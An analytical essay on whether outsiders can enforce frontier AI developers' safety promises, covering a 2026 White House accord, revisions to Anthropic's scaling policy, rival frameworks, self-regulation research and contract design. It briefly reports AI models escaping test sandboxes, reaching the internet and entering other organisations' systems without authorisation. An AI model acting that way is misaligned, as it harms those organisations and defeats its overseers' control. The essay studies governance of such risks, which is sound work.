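# Outside enforcement of frontier AI developers' safety commitments

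## What it takes for an outsider to enforce a safety promise

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments and the companies themselves worry that these models could help people attack computer networks or make biological and chemical weapons, and that a model might do damage nobody asked for. In 2026 several models came close to doing such unrequested damage. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own.

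Developers have responded largely with promises, which they make mainly in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Much of the usual content appears in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), to which sixteen organisations agreed. Each agreed to set thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and to check how close its models come to them. Each also agreed to describe how it will keep risk below the thresholds, such as by changing a model's behaviour or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them can run the model). If no measure can keep the risk below the thresholds, the organisation promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

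This is a serious promise, but each company assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is below the threshold, and the signatories can change their approach as long as they explain the change publicly. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check that they follow their own frameworks, so a company can meet that commitment by explaining that no outsider does.

### Three kinds of commitment

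A safety framework standing alone is a company's own policy. The company wrote it and can rewrite it, as several have done.

In a joint pledge, such as the Seoul commitments, several companies make the same promise together, usually in front of a government. A company that drops out is more conspicuous than one that edits a promise on its own website, because the other signatories remain for comparison and the host government may feel let down. But a joint pledge adds little legal force. The Seoul text describes its commitments as voluntary, and no signatory acquired a legal claim against any other.

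The third kind is a promise that a contract or statute makes binding, which gives somebody else a claim. Under a contract, the claim normally belongs to the other party, who may be able to demand money, stop performing its own side, or ask a court to order the company to keep its word. Under a statute, it belongs to whoever the legislature chose, often a public official. All three kinds of promise can have the same wording, and a promise can move from one kind to another. For instance, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out that law to matter well beyond the state.

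So how strongly a promise is worded is a poor guide to whether an outsider can enforce it. A company can vow in a blog post never to release a dangerous model without taking on a legal duty to anyone. But if its loan agreement requires a test report by the end of the quarter, failing to deliver one can put the whole loan at risk.

### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint pledge, on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. All the companies except Nvidia had also joined the Seoul commitments. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord is not limited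 to future AI that is more intelligent than people.

The terms fill about a page, under the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives them in some detail. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they pursue what their developers intend), during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
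2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The Accord contained no dates, but deadlines followed on 3 December 2026, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline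 for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The board committee's deadline is the softest, because the companies say only that they "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and auditors had no deadline for finishing any work.

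Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution and praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the Accord is not legally binding and names no auditors. The Accord sets no penalty for companies that break it and gives nobody the job of enforcing it. The nearest thing to a threat is one sentence in which the signatories accept that turning the four layers into laws or regulations may make sense over time.

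The attendees disagreed about how much they had achieved. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Both can be right, because a company can sincerely accept responsibility without giving anyone else a way to enforce it.

### The five tests

An enforcer is a party outside the company that can penalize it for breaking a promise. An outsider qualifies if it can detect a breach, has the right to act on what it finds, has a reason to act, can impose a large enough penalty, and cannot be removed by the company. An outsider that fails any of these five tests may still do useful work, but it cannot enforce the promise.

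The Accord is strongest on detection. Companies must announce a roadmap, so on 1 January 2027 anyone will be able to check which of them did. Whether a company has hired an auditor is also a yes-or-no fact, although none of the five December commitments requires it to name the auditor or publish the findings. The audit itself is a weaker check, because it tests whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company. A developer could design weak controls, run them as designed, and pass. If the audit does find a problem, the report goes to a committee of the company's own board, and the Accord gives outsiders no right to see it.

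To act on a breach, an outsider needs a source of authority, such as a contract clause that lets a supplier suspend service, a statute that lets an official seek a fine, or a legal duty whose breach lets an injured person sue. Without one, a journalist who can prove that a company skipped a test can only publish the story. The Accord creates no such authority. The task force could call the companies to a meeting and agree dates with them, but a company that misses a date faces no consequence under the Accord. The federal government has many other powers over these companies, and general law may give a claim to someone harmed by a false public statement, but those powers and claims don't depend on the Accord and weren't designed to enforce it.

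An outsider with the right to enforce a promise must also want to use it, and often has good reasons not to. A supplier that suspends a large customer loses the revenue, and an auditor that fails a client may lose the next engagement. Governments have mixed motives too. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. These remarks do not suggest an administration eager to punish a missed deadline, though a bad enough accident could change that. The public seems keener on enforcement. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried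 that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. But the public has no right to act under the Accord, and the limited power to enforce it lies with others.

How large a cost is large enough depends on what the company gains by breaking the promise, and on how likely the cost is to arrive. Write *G* for the gain from a breach, *p* for the chance that the outsider detects it, *q* for the chance that the outsider acts once it knows, and *C* for the cost it then imposes. A company that cares only about money will keep the promise when

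*p* × *q* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that keeping a promise means delaying a release, and that the delay would cost the developer $400 million. If the outsider has an even chance of noticing a breach and an even chance of acting on it, the penalty has to exceed $1.6 billion to outweigh the gain from breaking the promise. If the outsider is reluctant and acts only one time in ten, the figure rises to $8 billion. Real boards also respond to embarrassment, habit and conscience, so the calculation is a rough guide. It does show that the effects of weak detection and weak motive multiply, so the penalty has to make up for both.

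A penalty for breaking a safety promise has to be large enough for the developer to notice, and for a company of OpenAI's size that means one that is very large by ordinary commercial standards. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. One thousandth of that valuation is $1.4 billion. The penalty need not be a fine, and losing access to chips for a month might hurt more. Under the Accord, a company that breaks its word risks its reputation and makes legislation somewhat more likely. Those consequences are real, but nobody can say in advance how large they would be or make sure they happen.

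Finally, the company may be able to get rid of the enforcer. It can dismiss an auditor, switch suppliers, repay a lender early, or rewrite the promise so that nothing is left to enforce. This undermines enforcement if the company can do it quickly and cheaply enough to escape the consequences of a particular breach. A supplier that the company can replace only after a year may be secure enough if the breach comes to light within weeks. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and nothing in the terms stops it from hiring a different one after an unwelcome report. A signatory could also leave the Accord. The board committee is harder for managers to get rid of, but its members are directors of the company and therefore not outsiders, even if they are conscientious and independent of management.

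The Accord therefore passes the detection test in part and fails the other four. It may be more useful as a source of contract wording. An outsider could prove that a company had missed the commitment "Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026", and six companies have said publicly that they can meet it. An insurer or a lender could copy that sentence into a contract and add a duty to name the auditor and a consequence for missing the date, which would make the promise much closer to enforceable.

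### Monitoring, publicity and the candidate enforcers

Monitoring means finding out what a company does, publicity means telling other people, and enforcement means that someone with the right to do so penalizes the company for breaking a promise. They are easy to confuse because all three make a company uncomfortable. In September 2026, after the disclosures about models breaking into outside systems, the heads of some of the world's most valuable companies came to the White House and signed a promise to prevent such break-ins. Publicity very probably helped bring this about, but it did not settle what a company would owe if the same thing happened again, and newspapers cannot keep up that sort of pressure on every missed test. Publicity works better as a first step, when it alerts someone who has the right to enforce the promise and has been waiting for grounds to do so.

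Five kinds of outsider could plausibly hold such a right. Auditors, who examine a company's controls, could refuse to issue a certificate that the company needs for another purpose. Insurers can make a safety measure a condition of cover. Compute providers could suspend supply of the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Investors and lenders can attach covenants to their funding, which are terms that give them rights if the company does or fails to do something specified. Courts can order a company to pay or to stop, but only when asked by somebody with standing, the legal right to bring that claim.

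These roles overlap, and an enforcer is sometimes also one of the companies to be policed. Nvidia and Google both signed the Accord as companies making promises, but they also supply computing power to other AI developers, so they could enforce promises against their own customers and, in Google's case, its rivals. The other four kinds of enforcer depend on courts because they mostly act through contracts. The strength of a lender's threat to call in a loan, for example, depends on how likely the lender is to win in court if the company refuses to pay.

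## Why self-enforced promises erode

A frontier developer usually makes a safety promise years before it has to keep it. When Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, large language models were, as the company later put it, "essentially chat interfaces". The dangers it had promised to guard against had not arrived, and it was not yet earning most of the revenue that keeping the promise might cost it. Such promises weaken because the company benefits from them before it has to sacrifice anything, because rivals may not make the same sacrifice, and because the company can rewrite the rule and decide whether it applies.

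### The benefit comes first

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who sincerely makes it will want to drop it when the time comes to carry it out. Safety promises are prone to this, as some invented figures illustrate.

Suppose a developer promises to stop training if its models reach a dangerous capability before its safeguards are ready. Reaching the capability too early is the trigger, the stated event that obliges the developer to stop. Announcing the promise attracts recruits and customers and makes regulators somewhat more patient, benefits worth $50 million in total. The developer estimates a 2% chance that it will ever have to stop, which would cost it $2 billion. The expected cost is therefore $40 million, so the promise is worth making even for a company that intends to keep it.

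Two years later the models reach the capability and the safeguards are late. The company is now certain to lose $2 billion if it keeps its promise, and it already has the recruits and goodwill that the promise brought. If breaking the promise would cost it $300 million in reputation, it saves $1.7 billion by carrying on. This can happen even if the people who made the promise were sincere, and they may still be in charge and still mostly believe in it.

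An enforcer changes the later decision, because the company would stop if a breach also carried an expected penalty of more than $1.7 billion. The company would still have signed at the start, because the expected cost was only $40 million. But if the outsider had waited until the chance of stopping was 10%, the expected cost would have been $200 million and the company would have refused. An enforceable promise is easiest to get while the trigger still looks unlikely, but few people see a need for one then.

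### Rivals who keep going

A developer that pauses bears all the resulting losses itself, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. If its rivals carry on, that benefit may be small, because another company develops the dangerous capability anyway. This is a collective action problem, in which each company can prefer that all of them pause and still decide not to pause alone.

Anthropic goes further, arguing that a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one and lose the ability to do safety research on the best models, so pausing alone could make the world less safe. This argument is hard to dismiss, but it is also very convenient. Every company in the race can make it by pointing at the others, and an outsider cannot easily tell a company that believes it from one that finds it useful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced the same difficulty in September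 2026, when he told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a safety pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with them might be hard to reach.

Competition can also strengthen safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices lead others to improve theirs. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The companies' frameworks provide some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's, and eleven companies had done so by early 2026. But companies can also follow each other in weakening their practices, and the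 practices that impress recruits may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

### Amending the rule and judging the trigger

A company's reasons for rewriting its own rule often sound sensible. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reported several lapses. In one, it had finished a round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing, according to the company's online version log (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was trivial, and Anthropic reported a lapse that outsiders would probably never have found. Still, Anthropic could double the deadline it had missed, whereas a borrower who pays late cannot extend the loan alone.

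A change in May 2025 mattered more. Anthropic amended its standard for protecting model weights from theft, shortly before or after first applying the stricter set of safeguards that included it. The amendment changed a footnote listing the thieves the standard did not have to stop. The old footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new one excluded sophisticated insiders generally, and every insider whom a state had compromised.

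A safety commitment can erode without being amended if the company itself judges whether its triggers have been met. Anthropic found that its capability thresholds were much vaguer in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

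When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company has a reason to keep finding that it falls just short, because declaring the threshold crossed can bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, though it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have obliged it to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. Either honest uncertainty or avoidance could explain that sequence,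 and no outsider had the right to find out which it was.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model needed them.

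Anthropic's promise had an escape clause from the start, which Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. In an industry with several close competitors, this condition was much more likely to be met than the original one.

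Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from attackers backed by states | A duty at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | A duty, subject to the escape clause | A duty, whatever rivals do |
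| AI that automates AI research | Write an affirmative case that risks are acceptable | Pursue the goals in Anthropic's own safety roadmap |
| Rivals' safeguards | May lower its own if rivals' are weaker | Must try to match better ones at similar cost |
| Reporting on risk | Mostly model by model | An overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its main procedures. It also added a roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap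 Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. That may well be a real achievement, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had turned out to be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it might be impossible for one company to meet the higher levels alone. The research institute RAND had found that the strictest standard for securing model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

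Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with most of it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause by releasing a model would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. If Anthropic instead concludes in a Risk Report that the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead, neither will happen. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They also point to promises Anthropic could easily have made on its own but didn't, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

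They argue that openly dropping the promise was better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind, and they had never thought it was likely to pause anyway. It could also have used the promise's escape clause, but that would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot.

This defence is persuasive as long as nobody outside can enforce the promise. An enforcer would have made it harder to leave a promise formally in place while planning to escape it. But an enforcer with power over Anthropic alone would only have forced it to fall behind. Anthropic's main argument would be answered only if the same enforcer, or several acting in parallel, also had power over its closest rivals.

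Three smaller revisions followed within about three months, and they did not all loosen the policy. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated research and spelled out that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The company already had that right, but the policy used to impose a duty to pause. Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the Anthropic governance body that helps choose its directors, ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, effective 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

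The new policy had its first big test in November 2026. Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for automated research if it observes or expects twice as much progress in a year as it would otherwise make, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market flotation, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, which may be why the news appeared there first.

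Outsiders could check only part of the judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed an unredacted section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models confidential. The company deserves credit for declaring a trigger when it could have kept arguing, but doing so had also become much less burdensome.

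By 19 November the Financial Times had reported that part of the policy had taken effect, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The resulting duties are largely Anthropic's own plans to keep records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, test its models' alignment more systematically, and do ambitious security research. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

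### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main rivals also made their promises depend on what other developers do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk under the framework.

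Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. When it revised the framework in February 2025, it noted that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. In September 2025 it extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Like Anthropic, it has covered new risks and added procedures while making its most expensive duties conditional.

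If developers promise to hold back only as long as their competitors do, all of their promises can lapse without anyone breaking one. Suppose three developers make this promise and one of them releases a doubtful model. Each of the other two decides for itself whether the release was bad enough to free it from its promise. If both decide that it was and stop holding back, the first developer is no longer bound either.

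OpenAI has since argued for stricter practice in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the sort that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called that ideal "an aspirational north star". An aspiration gives outsiders even less to enforce than a conditional promise does, though it could become the basis for a binding requirement.

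### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Sixteen companies eventually signed. The best count of which promises they kept comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025), which used a detailed scoring rubric to check for public evidence that each company had done what it promised.

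OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company may guard its weights well without saying how, and silence is easiest to excuse when the subject is security, so the low scores don't show that companies left their weights unprotected. But two years after the pledge, an outsider could not have told from public sources whether most of them had kept their promise to protect model weights.

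### Self-regulation in other industries

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation than AI developers, whose frameworks are only a few years old. In 1984 a toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety principles that every member had to adopt. In its first years the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the principles.

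King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox argue that poor performers could protect themselves with the programme's good reputation without paying for improvements.

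Responsible Care may have raised expectations for the whole chemical industry and led non-members to improve too, in which case comparing them with members understates its benefit. Frontier AI developers are also far fewer than chemical companies, so one that falls short is easier to notice. But a public register recorded chemical companies' emissions, and nothing like it exists for AI risk.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when such promises do work. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor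 compliance record. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's good intentions but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Their findings bear on AI in two ways. The collective action problem calls for close surveillance of competitors as well as the company itself, since a company can be careful without falling behind if it knows that its rivals have to be careful too. The result on threats is less encouraging for anyone designing an enforcement scheme, because a company that signs only to get out of trouble may do the minimum. An enforcer will therefore probably get more from a sanction agreed in advance than from a pledge extracted after a scandal. The White House Accord followed a run of embarrassing incidents, so its signatories may have had this weaker motive.

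### A model of promises backed by sanctions

Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues (2022) model these ideas mathematically in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their evolutionary model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, rather than working out the best one in advance. Pairs of developers race for a large prize, and each chooses to work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is faster by a factor *s*, but carries a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

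A simplified version that leaves out the running costs and small early rewards shows the main result. Let *B* be the prize's value per unit of time to a developer that works safely and wins it alone. Two safe developers share it and expect *B*/2 each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner but may lose everything, so each expects *s*(1 − *r*)*B*/2. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize and expects *s*(1 − *r*)*B*, and the safe one gets nothing.

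Both developers do better under safety when *s*(1 − *r*) < 1, or

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival expects *B*/4 from working safely and 3*s*(1 − *r*)*B*/4 from working unsafely. Safety pays better for that developer only when

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work and the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if everyone were safe, but developers who copy success still drift towards being unsafe. Above 78%, they no longer do. Below 33%, the faster method is better for the developers even with the risk, and punishing every unsafe developer would hold back useful work.

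Han and colleagues compared punishing all unsafe developers with a more selective rule. Developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to work safely, and only those who sign and then break it face a sanction. They found that this rule can produce more safety at middle levels of risk while avoiding much of the over-regulation at low levels. The rule needs the sanction because without it, an unsafe developer can sign, benefit from its partner's caution and race ahead.

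The model leaves out some of the hardest problems. In it, a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it, whereas the main worry about frontier AI is harm to everyone else. Once harm to others is counted, society will want safety at much lower levels of risk than developers do, and the argument for leaving non-signers alone weakens. The model also depends on someone being able to tell when a signer has cheated. It gives good reason to combine voluntary promises with enforcement, but leaves open who the enforcer should be.

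### The pauses of 2026

Developers do sometimes stop of their own accord, as two did in 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days, with tighter security and no internet access.

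OpenAI stopped to fix a problem that threatened its own interests, since a model that can get out of its test environment endangers the company's systems and business. Stopping may also have cost less than it seems. OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it had closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription to new customers, and chips that are not training a model can often serve paying users. The company also decided by itself when the repairs were good enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to Reuters, about three weeks after it happened, so no one outside could question the decision beforehand.

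Anthropic's delay is a better test, because no particular incident forced it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and had limited internal use of one frontier model. Amodei called such delays "costly" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work.

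Six weeks is a substantial delay in an industry where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that existing models stayed on sale and smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei expects this research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Even so, the delay is more than one would expect from a company thinking only of the next quarter. It is also awkward for anyone who puts much faith in written promises, because Anthropic had deleted its promise to pause nine months earlier.

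Outside pressure probably helped. Anthropic had floated on the stock market on 19 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters that day, several prominent safety researchers who had broken with the company, and a coalition that had just declared it unsafe. Investors did not punish the delay. Shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If markets reliably rewarded caution, many safety promises would need no outside enforcement. But one day's price is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short delay. Investors might react differently to a year-long pause, or to one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

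Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic, observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. That seems a fair description of both companies, and it is the problem for anyone who has to rely on them. Anthropic will extend its delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, so the company that loses money from the delay also decides when it ends. A dissatisfied outsider can complain but cannot prevent the pretraining run from starting.

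Amodei's essay also gives a rough idea of how much more a company would do if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei presents his company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. For the law, which would also bind his competitors, Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his company has so far chosen on its own.

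## Writing a promise whose breach can be proved

Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to an enforceable term than most safety promises because it specifies a starting event and a number of days. To enforce it, though, an outsider would have to know when training ended, tell research on future models apart from other research, see the company's records, and stop the company from shortening the wait. A complete term settles all of this in advance by specifying a trigger, a duty, a deadline, the evidence the company must hand over, who decides whether there was a breach, the exceptions, and who must consent to amendments.

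### Trigger, duty and deadline

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a primer in 2024 on what it called if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer delays the model until certain protections are in place. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree on the rule, because those who think it is decades away expect the rule to impose little burden. But the commitment has to state both the capability and the protections it triggers. Google DeepMind's framework at the time listed dangerous capabilities and possible protections without matching one to the other, so reaching a threshold did not oblige the company to adopt any particular protection.

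An enforceable trigger is an event that outsiders can see or that leaves a record. One deadline in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lacks such a trigger. Anthropic promises to publish a discussion of any model that it uses only internally and that may pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. It has 30 days to publish, starting when it determines that a model fits this description, so it could take a year to decide and still meet the deadline. The 30 days could instead start when the hundredth employee gets access to the model, which the company's systems would log.

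The duty should be an act that the company either performs or doesn't. Anthropic promises to "ask" its outside reviewers to comment publicly on a Risk Report within 30 days, and it keeps that promise by sending the request, even if no comment ever appears. It also promises to keep its safety practices in line with its latest Risk Report or else to report noteworthy changes. It can therefore drop a safeguard without breaking this promise, provided that it mentions the fact later. (The policy adds that Anthropic should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, which is harder still to prove or disprove.)

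Deadlines are the easiest part to get right. A fixed date, such as "by 31 December", makes a missed deadline easy to prove. Anthropic's interval for compliance reviews is "on approximately an annual basis", so a breach could still be disputed in the fourteenth month without a review.

### Evidence and the decider

A developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own conduct. The promise should therefore list the records the developer must hand over and the date each is due, and should treat failure to hand them over as a breach in itself. Otherwise, a developer that has broken its promise has an incentive to withhold the evidence.

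Once a review begins under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a nearly complete Risk Report and may publish their disagreements, including disagreements about what Anthropic redacted from the public version. But Anthropic largely controls when a review is required. Version 3.0 of the policy requires one only if the report covers "highly capable" models and its public version is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are significant.

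Someone also has to rule on whether a breach occurred. If the developer decides, the promise is self-enforced again. If the other party to the contract decides, enforcement is quick, but few developers would give a lender or an insurer that power without getting a lot in return. Courts are independent but slow, and most judges know little about machine learning. A contract can instead name an expert or a small panel to rule within weeks, and leave the courts to enforce the ruling. The parties should choose and pay the experts before any dispute arises, because afterwards each side will object to anyone it expects to rule against it.

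### Exceptions and amendments

Exceptions weaken a promise least when they form a short, closed list and the company must prove that one applies. If the company only has to believe that an exception applies, the exception can nullify the promise.

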